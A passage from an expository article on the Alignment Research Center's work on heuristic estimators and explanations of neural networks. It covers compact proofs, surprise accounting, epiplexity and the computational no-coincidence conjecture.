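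Christiano and colleagues care most about explanation. Sampling cannot explain why a circuit usually returns 1, because it gives the same result for a readable circuit as for a deliberately scrambled version of it. Removing the randomness would not solve this. Wu points out that using a fixed list of pseudorandom inputs would make the procedure deterministic, but it would still generalise from checked inputs to unchecked ones.

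A structural argument can justify generalising from a few inputs to all of them. If somebody proves that a 30-bit circuit ignores all but six of its bits, only 64 cases matter. Evaluating one input for each case then gives the exact average, and an estimator that respects proofs has to return it. Christiano and colleagues expect practical reasoning to combine structural arguments with samples. They study structural arguments alone because they think these are simpler and because fewer people have tried to formalise them.

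### Properties chosen to fit a conclusion

In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér proposed answering questions about primes by imagining a random set that contains each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. If such a set almost always has some feature, the primes probably have it too. The model needs corrections because it doesn't account for primes above 2 being odd. An obvious way to make them is to choose any provable property of the primes and treat the primes as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues warn that this method can support any conclusion.

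For example, the model gives about even odds that some distant stretch of numbers contains an odd number of twin prime pairs. The primes have the property "either the set has an odd number of pairs in that stretch, or it matches the primes exactly below 1,000", because they match themselves. A random set matches the primes below 1,000 with a probability of less than one in 10^100, so nearly every random set with the property has an odd number of pairs in the stretch. Conditioning on the property therefore makes an odd number virtually certain under the model. The same proof works with "even" in place of "odd", and leads to the opposite conclusion.

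Penalizing length excludes contrived classes like the one for Eric, but it doesn't favor either of these two properties, because both are short and they are the same length. Using both at once helps. A set that has both properties must match the primes below 1,000, which returns the odds to about even. But someone arguing for "odd" can then replace 1,000 with 2,000 and raise the same problem again.

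### Arguments chosen selectively

Even an ideal estimator's estimate can move further from the truth after a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, with no evidence about which, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. An argument then proves that A is +1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2. If fair coins decide the signs, this happens a quarter of the time. The argument still helps on average, because it reduces the expected squared error from 3 to 2.

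That average applies when nobody has looked at the values before choosing which to reveal. In a sum of 100 such terms, 50 of them +1 and 50 −1, a person who reveals only the positive terms raises the estimate from 0 to 50, while the true sum is 0. Each revealed value is correct, and the estimator processes each one properly.

Christiano and colleagues use infinite sums to examine several possible remedies in an appendix. In one sum, the xth term is 1/x^(2/3) with a random sign. The sum converges with probability 1, and its standard deviation is only about 1.9. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so someone who reveals only those can push the estimate as high as they like, reaching 100 after about 150,000 terms. An opponent can then reveal negative terms to push it just as far down, and the estimate may never converge.

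Letting two sides take turns doesn't solve the problem, even if all their arguments have the same length. Suppose each numerator is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is still 0, but the side arguing for a high value moves the estimate more with each term it reveals. After a million turns each, the estimate would be near 59, although the true sum has a standard deviation of about 2.7. Proven limits on the quantity don't guarantee that the estimate settles either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected arguments can keep moving its estimate back and forth between values close to those limits forever.

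Capping the total length of the arguments limits the damage in a finite sum, but it also limits the benefit. If people may reveal only ten of the 100 terms, a selective arguer can move the estimate by at most 10, but ten terms chosen without looking reduce the typical error only from 10 to about 9.5. Capping search has a similar effect, since someone who can examine only ten terms will find about five that suit their case. Fixing the order in advance, so that the reasoner always takes the terms from first to last, removes the arguer's choice.

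The estimator could also correct for selection if it had information about how the arguer chose which terms to reveal. If somebody promises to reveal every positive term among the 100 and reveals 50, the other 50 must be negative, and the sum is 0. A heuristic estimator as defined in 2022 cannot draw this inference, because it receives the arguments without information about how they were chosen. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem affected only badly behaved quantities like these sums. They wrote that if it affected quantities in general, it would call the whole project into question.

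### The search for an estimator

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. In 2024, Neyman constructed an estimator for yes-or-no circuits that runs in polynomial time and satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. It collects every linear relation that the arguments prove and finds a set of estimates consistent with all of them. There are usually many such sets, and the algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily.

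If the estimator chooses the centre of the permitted region, which seems more principled, irrelevant facts can change its estimates. In Neyman's example, nothing is known about three circuits, and each has an estimate of 1/2. Adding facts about a fourth circuit, which returns 1 when all three do, moves each of the three estimates to 14/25, even though those facts would hold whatever the three circuits were.

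Neyman also proved that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs, and always give estimates between 0 and 1. P = PP would mean that efficient programs can count the solutions to a large class of logical puzzles, which researchers generally believe is impossible.

The proof uses a puzzle with k conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition involves three variables and fails only if they take one forbidden combination of values. Neyman builds a circuit that takes the variables and the forbidden combinations as inputs and returns 1 if every condition holds. A short proof shows that the circuit's average output is (7/8)^k. For each condition and each of its eight possible forbidden combinations, another short proof shows that the circuit returns 0 whenever the variables take that combination. With 100 conditions, there are 801 short proofs.

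By linearity, the estimates for the individual inputs in each failing group must average 0, so if none is negative, they are all 0. The remaining inputs make up exactly (7/8)^k of the total, so their estimates must all be 1 to give the right overall average without exceeding 1. The estimator is therefore correct on every input. Fixing the forbidden values to those of a given puzzle then yields the exact share of that puzzle's possible answers that are solutions.

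A small set of easy arguments thus forces the exact computation, just as three frequencies did for the AND of two bits. The theorem doesn't rule out the properties on the 2022 list, which require an estimate to stay between 0 and 1 only when an argument proves those limits for the circuit. But it implies that an efficient estimator with those properties must sometimes return an impossible probability, such as −0.2, when it hasn't been given such a proof.

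In October 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the example of the twenty digits, the first digit raises the estimate from 90 to 90.5. Before the estimator is given that digit, its best guess about its next estimate should be 90. They found this requirement hard to use as a test, because a program could detect questions about its own estimates and return the required answer by a special rule.

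They also tried a version that avoids such questions. It requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a population of similar quantities and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors, as in multiaccuracy. In one of two test problems, even finding a linear estimator of this kind was at least as hard as counting solutions to logical puzzles. In the other problem, the estimator sometimes gave negative values for a quantity that had to be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

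In March 2025 Wu wrote that there was still no satisfactory list of properties for a universal estimator, "much less a construction". Wu treated the universal program as an aspiration and built estimators for particular quantities, such as the average output of a neural network. The designer of each estimator builds in the relations it tracks, so it needs no separate arguments and nobody can mislead it with a selective set of arguments. However, the designer has to decide in advance which relations matter.

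## Measuring how good an explanation is for its cost, 2024 to 2026

A designer choosing which relations an estimator tracks needs a way to weigh accuracy against computation. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to score this trade-off, starting with formal proofs, whose length is easy to measure.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had different random starting points and gave the right answer 99.92 percent of the time on average. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. They compared this exhaustive check with 101 shorter ways of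 proving that a network reaches some level of accuracy.

Each proof combines a program with a general theorem. The program takes the network's weights, the numbers set during training, and returns a figure. The theorem shows that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with the same design. The theorem is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns zero performs no arithmetic, but it proves only that the network is right at least 0 percent of the time. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

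Proofs between these extremes need some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that it gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, then copies the number with the most attention into its answer. One proof uses the network's design to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the input 5, 9, 60, 12, it checks simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 60, 12 and 9, 9, 60, 12, which have the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive check and guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy on average.

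The other 100 proofs are shorter still. They simplify parts of the network and assume the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out. The last column of the table shows how many numbers it would still take to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
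| "At least 0 percent" | 0 | 0% | – |
| Short proof, worst cases taken separately | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Short proof, averages moved first | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sequences of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |

The two short proofs take about the same number of operations, but one guarantees twice as much. The difference comes from how they combine worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a switch. With the switch off, the first part is 0 and the second is within 1 of 0. With it on, the first part is 10 and the second is within 1 of −10, so the sum is never below −1 in either position. Adding the worst case of each part gives 0 − 11 = −11, which assumes that the switch is off for the first part and on for the second. The better proof first moves the second part's average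 for each switch position into the first part. The first part is then 0 in both positions and the remainder is at least −1, so adding the worst cases gives a bound of −1.

Understanding also mattered when proofs were the same length. Some proofs replace the network's table of attention scores with a single simple pattern. Their guarantees were tighter for networks whose real table was closer to that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

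The guarantees weaken quickly because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately introduces only small errors, but their worst-case combination is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some of the short proofs guarantee correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, an accuracy of 0.0003 percent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. They note that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the network.

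### An estimate instead of a guarantee

A proof has to bound every interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Jacob Hilton, 2024) argues that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC prefers to presume independence and approximate the errors instead of bounding them.

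Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a transformer of the same design that read ten distinct numbers instead of four, giving about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Wu estimated the average probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The method tracks each quantity through the network as ten values, one for each tenth of its distribution, and treats most quantities as independent when combining them. It took about three seconds and gave 0.99992, compared with a true value of 0.99990.

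A guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Wu's harder test used 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight, and the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. ARC points out that this is much closer than the proofs get, although the two studies used different inputs and different measures of accuracy. The comparison also leaves out one advantage of a proof, which is that its guarantee can never be too high.

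### Surprise accounting

Proof length and accuracy have different units, so the table above cannot show whether 95.3 percent for 34 million operations is better than 70.2 percent for 2 million. ARC's surprise accounting measures both sides of the trade-off in bits. The surprise of a fact is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, so a fact with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and a fact with probability 1/8 carries 3. The score for an explanation is

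total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The surprise of an explanation counts how often it relies on something that just happens to be true. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of the two is lower.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each made up of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

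Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the 256 outputs carry 256 bits. A simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

Each wire in the top half has a matching wire in the bottom half, and these pairs follow a further pattern. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, while in every later layer either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits because there are 15 pairs. As a result, matching wires tend to carry opposite values. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves with each layer and is −1/8 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises from 75 to 78.125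 percent, and the total becomes 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

Finally, each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other. This takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half's output is always the opposite of the top half's, so joining the two with OR always gives TRUE. Nothing is left to explain, so the total is 23 bits.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
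|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more, but the pattern of AND and OR gates saves nothing without it. So someone who adds patterns one at a time, keeping each only if the total falls noticeably, would stop at 107.25 bits.

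ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A random circuit of this shape has all 23 features about once in 8.4 million tries, which is 23 bits of selection. For a trained network, the amount of selection is roughly its number of weights, or about 8,500 for Wu's transformer. Wu didn't do the calculation but strongly suspected that the estimate exceeded this amount.

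### One input or many

ARC scores explanations of all 256 outputs together. The following figures apply the same formula to smaller sets of inputs and are not part of ARC's example. With a default of one half, a single output has 1 bit of surprise, so even a perfect explanation can save only 1 bit.

| Inputs to explain | No explanation | Final OR | Final OR and NOT pattern | All patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
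| 1 | **1** | 1.4 | 16.4 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | **5.2** | 19.6 | 23 |
| 54 | 54 | 23.4 | 35.2 | **23** |
| 256 | 256 | 107.25 | 107.17 | **23** |

For one input, giving no explanation scores best. Mentioning the OR gate scores better than no explanation from two inputs, and the full explanation scores best only from 54, because it takes 23 bits however many inputs it covers. Someone who wants the output for one input should just run the circuit, which takes a few dozen operations.

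The score also covers networks that have memorised facts. A lookup table that lists each fact separately is a poor explanation if a shorter pattern accounts for many of the facts. If no explanation has a lower total, ARC accepts the lookup table as good enough.

### Which circuits count as typical

The main objection to surprise accounting is that its bit counts depend on a reference class of circuits. The OR gate counts as 1 bit only if the circuit comes from a class in which each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. If there were four equally likely types of gate, each of the eight facts about gates would count as 2 bits, and the full explanation would total 31 bits instead of 23.

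Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it to make the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR gate. Every circuit built this way returns TRUE on every input, so relative to this narrower class, the behaviour is not surprising at all and needs no explanation. Under the specificity rule, one would use this class, or the class that contains only this circuit, and every score would then be zero.

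Hilton has acknowledged that the choice of class is arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. ARC wants to allow explanations that use other classes or combine several, but Hilton described the core problem as unresolved.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a standard way of choosing a statistical model. Minimum description length picks the model with the smallest total of its own length and the length of the data when written with its help. Hilton regards the two methods as versions of the same idea applied to different problems. Given the 256 inputs and outputs as data, minimum description length would choose a circuit that ignores its input and always returns TRUE. In surprise accounting, the explanation must show why the original circuit always returns TRUE, so that circuit can't be replaced with a simpler one.

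### Paying for a narrow class

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a theory that directly penalizes narrowness. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* reproduces the short abstract that is Kolmogorov's only written record of the theory, and works out the theory in full.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The complexity of a finite set S, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that lists its members. A reasoner can describe x in two parts, by describing a set that contains it and then giving its position in the list. The position takes about log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function gives the smallest number of position bits for each limit α on the length of the set's description:

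h(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

The example is a string of 1,000 bits made by tossing a coin 500 times and writing each result twice. The description lengths in the table are rough but plausible.

| Set that contains the string | Bits to describe the set | Bits to find the string in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
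| Those that write every bit twice | 30 | 500 | 530 |
| Those that also share its first 100 tosses | 130 | 400 | 530 |
| The string alone | 530 | 0 | 530 |

The one-member set is allowed, but its description has to contain the whole string, so its total is no lower than that of the set of doubled strings. The total can never fall more than a constant below K(x). Under this theory, the preferred set is the one with the shortest description among those that reach this minimum. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call it the minimal sufficient statistic, and here it is the set of doubled strings. Its 30-bit description captures the structure, and the other 500 bits are noise. Narrowing the set further would only add some of that noise to its description.

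Vereshchagin and Vitányi compare this to sending a picture of rain over a slow connection, where the sender can transmit that it is raining and let the receiver place the drops at random. They also prove that, for each limit on the description's length, the smallest set is one in which the string is about as typical as possible. A search through programs can keep finding better sets, but no program can calculate in general how well the best one fits.

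Moshe Koppel later used computable functions instead of sets. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) defines a string's sophistication as the length of the shortest such function that gives a near-shortest two-part description. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) describes it as the amount of "non-random" information in the description. A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses both have low sophistication, because a few words describe everything regular about either.

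### Why the theory needs a time limit

Kolmogorov's theory works well for coin tosses but fails for the outputs of known programs. The output of a program has a description no longer than the program and its input, plus a constant. For example, a short program could print the first 10³⁰ digits of pi, although no computer could finish running it. The set containing only this string of digits therefore has a very short description, and the theory ranks it above the set of all digit strings of that length. This is the original problem with the specificity rule, and it arises because the theory counts a program's length but not its running time.

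*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that sophistication can't be repaired just by comparing descriptions with the shortest program that prints the string within a time limit. Sophistication requires a function that returns an output for every input. This rules out a universal interpreter, which runs any program it receives, because some programs never stop. With a time limit, however, a timer can make the interpreter stop and print 0. The interpreter is then a valid function for every string, with the string's shortest fast program as its input, so every string has the same small sophistication, however much structure it has.

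Their own measure applies to a random source of data, X, instead of a single string. A program P qualifies as a model if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability of any possible string and can also generate random strings with those probabilities. The best model, P*, is the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of P* in bits is the epiplexity of the data, a name Finzi and colleagues made from "epistemic complexity". The average of log₂(1/P*(X)) is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to an observer with T steps. As in surprise accounting, both are measured in bits and the aim is to minimize their sum. However, the model here predicts data, whereas ARC's explanations must account for a particular circuit or network.

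The timer trick fails under this definition because a model has to calculate probabilities within the limit. A short seed that generates a string helps only if the model can work back from the string to the seed in time. For example, a secure generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time sees at most 256 bits of randomness in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of such generators has nearly as much entropy as real coin tosses and almost no structure. The best model such an observer can use is the wide class in which every string is equally likely.

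Proving that data have high epiplexity is harder. Finzi and colleagues show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that is only about 20 bits, up to a constant factor. The evidence that some data contain far more structure comes from experiments.

### Measuring structure with neural networks

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use them as the models. They roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between the training curve and its final level. For example, if a network's prediction error falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. In a more rigorous method, they train a second network on data generated by the first and add up the differences between their predictions. This takes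 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

The clearest experiments by Finzi and colleagues use cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Three equally simple rules gave very different results. The networks quickly learned to predict rule 15, which leaves little structure or randomness to measure. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results looked completely random. Rule 54 produced both randomness and a lot of structure, and the networks kept improving with more compute.

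A further experiment with rule 54 compared a network that wrote out the intermediate rows, and so could apply the rule step by step, with one that predicted the final row directly. With little compute, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Finzi and colleagues think the direct network was learning which patterns move across the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step network suddenly became better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. A reasoner needs only the short rule if it has enough compute to apply it exactly, and otherwise needs a longer description that takes less time to use.

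The order of the data also affects its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Recovering the moves from the position is much harder than working out the position from the moves, and putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. Networks trained on that order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were much better at judging which side was ahead.

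Among natural datasets, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images looked random, mostly because exact pixel values are hard to predict. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images. They stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network extracts, not whether the structure is useful for a given task.

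### From a score to a search

ARC hopes to find explanations of networks by minimising total surprise with gradient descent, the method used to train the networks. That requires a score that a computer can calculate quickly at every step. Epiplexity does not provide one yet. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally gives a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch of training data.

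A score can also reward the wrong explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines a network that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. Most scores would be higher for an explanation that derives both facts from gravity. A search guided by such a score could use up its budget rediscovering physics the network never learned, and fail to explain behaviour that matters for safety.

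In a 2026 reply on the same page, ARC now imagines a family of estimators instead of a single one, with one for each compute budget and all using the same explanation. For a network with a trillion weights, the explanation would contain roughly a trillion numbers and would help answer typical questions about the network. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, and estimators with larger budgets would compute more of them. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

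### AlphaZero and a series of programs

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center uses AlphaZero to illustrate what such an explanation might contain. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games only by playing against itself, so a short program with the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines every weight in the finished network. The network is therefore very simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but using this description means repeating the training, which Finzi and colleagues put at thousands of hours on specialised chips. The weights take up megabytes, but somebody who has them can skip the training.

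Winer suggests that the right advice for an estimator may be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. A reasoner could then use the shortest program that fits the compute budget. For rule 54, the step-by-step rule and the longer catalogue of moving patterns would be two entries in such a series.

Finzi and colleagues consider this kind of trade-off unusual at realistic budgets. For natural data, they expect more compute to reveal more structure, so the best model gets longer as the budget grows. They think a much shorter description, such as a simulation of basic physics, might exist but would take too much computation to use. AlphaZero is a better candidate for such a trade-off because the short program is known and people have run it. The programs in the middle of the series are still missing. Winer describes this part of ARC's research as half-baked because the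 group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

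## Whether a short explanation exists and can be found, 2025 to 2026

An estimator that stops short of exact computation treats quantities as independent unless its arguments show a relation between them. If a circuit behaves in a very unlikely way and nothing shorter than the full calculation explains why, then no shorter argument can correct the estimate. Anyone who relies on such an estimator therefore has to assume that very surprising behaviour has a reason, and that stating and checking the reason takes less work than running the program on every input.

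Mathematicians make a similar assumption. Timothy Gowers asked why they often believe unproved statements, such as the claim that every digit is equally common in pi. His answer is that "if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. Eric Neyman discusses this answer in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

Suppose 3s made up 11 percent of the first million digits of pi. A million random digits would include about 100,000 3s, with a standard deviation of 300, so the count would be 33 standard deviations too high. Gowers would expect there to be a reason, either a proof or a convincing heuristic argument. Someone reasoning by induction would predict that the excess continues, but the reason might apply only to the early digits.

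Many true statements need no explanation. Wu checked that the first 100,000 digits of pi contain more odd digits than even ones. Probably no argument shows this without a long calculation, but random digits would also include more odd than even ones about half the time. Hilton counts a coincidence that takes n bits to state as outrageous only if its probability is far below 2^-n. Ten bits can pick out any of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance, about ten will come true by luck.

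### Neyman's conjecture

In February 2025, Neyman published a precise version of the principle, a conjecture about reversible circuits that ARC had formulated in 2023. Every gate in such a circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so no two inputs to the whole circuit give the same output. Neyman's circuits have 3n input and output bits each. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

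A random shuffle almost never has this property. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^-n chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, this is about one in 10^445. Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a row of 3n NOT gates flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

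The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some structure that a short message can point out. Formally, there is a checker, V, that receives a circuit and an advice string, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with P, V accepts some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, V rejects every advice string.

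Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers. Each layer has n gates, drawn from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates and wired at random. The table compares the number of bits needed to describe such a circuit with the surprise of P, assuming random circuits behave like random shuffles.

| n | Bits to describe the circuit | Surprise of P, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26,000 | 1,500 |
| 15 | 94,000 | 47,000 |
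| 20 | 230,000 | 1.5 million |
| 30 | 830,000 | 1.5 billion |

At n = 10 or 15, there are so many circuits that some will have P by luck. By n = 20, there are far too few circuits for that, so any circuit with P should have it for a reason.

V doesn't have to establish that P is true. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits then no longer matter, which leaves 2^n cases, each with a 2^-n chance of violating P, so P holds with a probability of about 37 percent. V must accept the circuits of this type that satisfy P, so ARC thinks advice that points out the untouched bits should be enough, even though most such circuits violate P. This advice puts the circuit in a narrower reference class, in which P is no longer surprising.

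The 99 percent makes the conjecture much weaker than it would be if V had to reject every circuit without P. That stronger version would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsolvable logical puzzle has a short, easily checked proof that it has no solution. For any such puzzle, one can build a circuit whose input includes a proposed solution and ends in n spare bits. The circuit leaves the spare bits alone if the solution works and flips them if it doesn't, so it has P exactly when the puzzle has no solution. ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes that NP and coNP differ.

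An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits with one output bit and required a reason whenever a circuit always returns 1. This version failed because many deep random circuits give the same output on every input, so the behaviour isn't surprising. A checker could also ignore the advice and try a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help with P, because only one in 2^n of the relevant inputs to a typical reversible circuit violates P.

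### What would refute it

Refuting the conjecture means showing that every efficient checker fails, either by missing some circuit with P or by accepting advice for more than 1 percent of random circuits. Nobody can do this by presenting a family of strange circuits with a proof that they all have P, because a checker could accept that proof as the advice. Neyman replied that a disproof might still show that every checker misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

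Disproving the conjecture would be a major result because it would also show that NP and coNP differ. If they were equal, some checker would accept exactly the circuits with P, and the conjecture would hold as long as P is rare. Neyman expects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some large circuit has P by luck.

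The evidence so far is indirect. ARC looked at small circuits with P, and Neyman reports that their structure was obvious. This is weak support because Neyman's argument is about large circuits, and because about one in 10,000 random shuffles has P by chance when n = 3.

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC also describes a version of the principle that it proved for triangles in random graphs. If a graph has three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1/100, it should have about a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. ARC's threshold for an outrageous number of triangles at this size is somewhat above ten million. With advice, a checker that runs too quickly to count the triangles can still accept every large enough graph above the threshold while rejecting nearly all random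 graphs. ARC decided that it would learn little from a setting as simple as graphs and moved on to circuits.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, given an extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. This makes the weak form more consequential if true, but no more likely to be true. In the same discussion, ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

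Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. But a refutation might rest on a few exceptional circuits, which would leave open whether training ever produces anything like them.

### Wide random networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) tried to bring the conjecture closer to neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as they are for random reversible circuits.

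They proved that the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input, decides whether very wide networks do this. The outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is nonlinear but doesn't average zero unless 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, is subtracted from its output.

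The proof tracks the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs. Each layer changes it by a fixed formula, and a correlation of zero stays at zero only if the activation function averages zero. If the correlation starts at 0.5, ten layers of ReLU raise it to about 0.90, while ten layers of ReLU shifted to average zero lower it to about 0.05.

The theorem applies to networks with no bias terms and with random, normally distributed weights, scaled to keep the signal the same size from layer to layer. No input can be a multiple of another. The proof also relies on an approximation that drops small terms of order one over the width squared. The remaining dependence shrinks exponentially with depth only if the width grows fast enough, which for most activation functions means exponentially with depth. The dependence therefore falls only polynomially with the size of the network, whereas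 for random reversible circuits it falls exponentially.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of Neyman's conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. Each input is +1 or −1, and the surprising property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

But the property as stated isn't rare. Each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^-n. There are 2^n inputs, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 37 percent of networks have no such input, and no checker can accept all of these networks while rejecting 99 percent of all networks.

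Asking only about the first n/2 outputs would fix this. A network would then have 2^(n/2) such inputs on average, and the chance of having none would be about e^(−2^(n/2)), assuming independence. The theorem still wouldn't establish a probability that small. It covers a fixed set of inputs, and the full set of 2^n violates one of its conditions because it contains the negative of every input.

### Explanations that exist but stay hidden

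Even if Neyman's conjecture is true and the advice exists, someone still has to find it, and Wu treats these as separate requirements. The solution to a logical puzzle is a short proof that the puzzle can be solved, but finding it may take exponential time. Researchers expect the search to take that long even for typical random puzzles of the right density.

Wu hopes that heuristic arguments will be easier to find than proofs because they have to meet a lower standard. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages, but a heuristic argument for most of the theorem fits in a paragraph. Perfect nth powers are rare among large numbers. If "a is an nth power", "b is an nth power" and "a + b is an nth power" are independent, the expected number of solutions to xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ is finite whenever n is above 3. The case n = 3 needs further facts about elliptic curves. Such examples are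 encouraging, but mathematicians may have chosen to study these statements partly because heuristic arguments for them were available, and a trained network's behaviour is not selected in this way.

Cryptography has the clearest example of a short explanation that exists but takes too much computation to find. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs without changing what they compute, is possible. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

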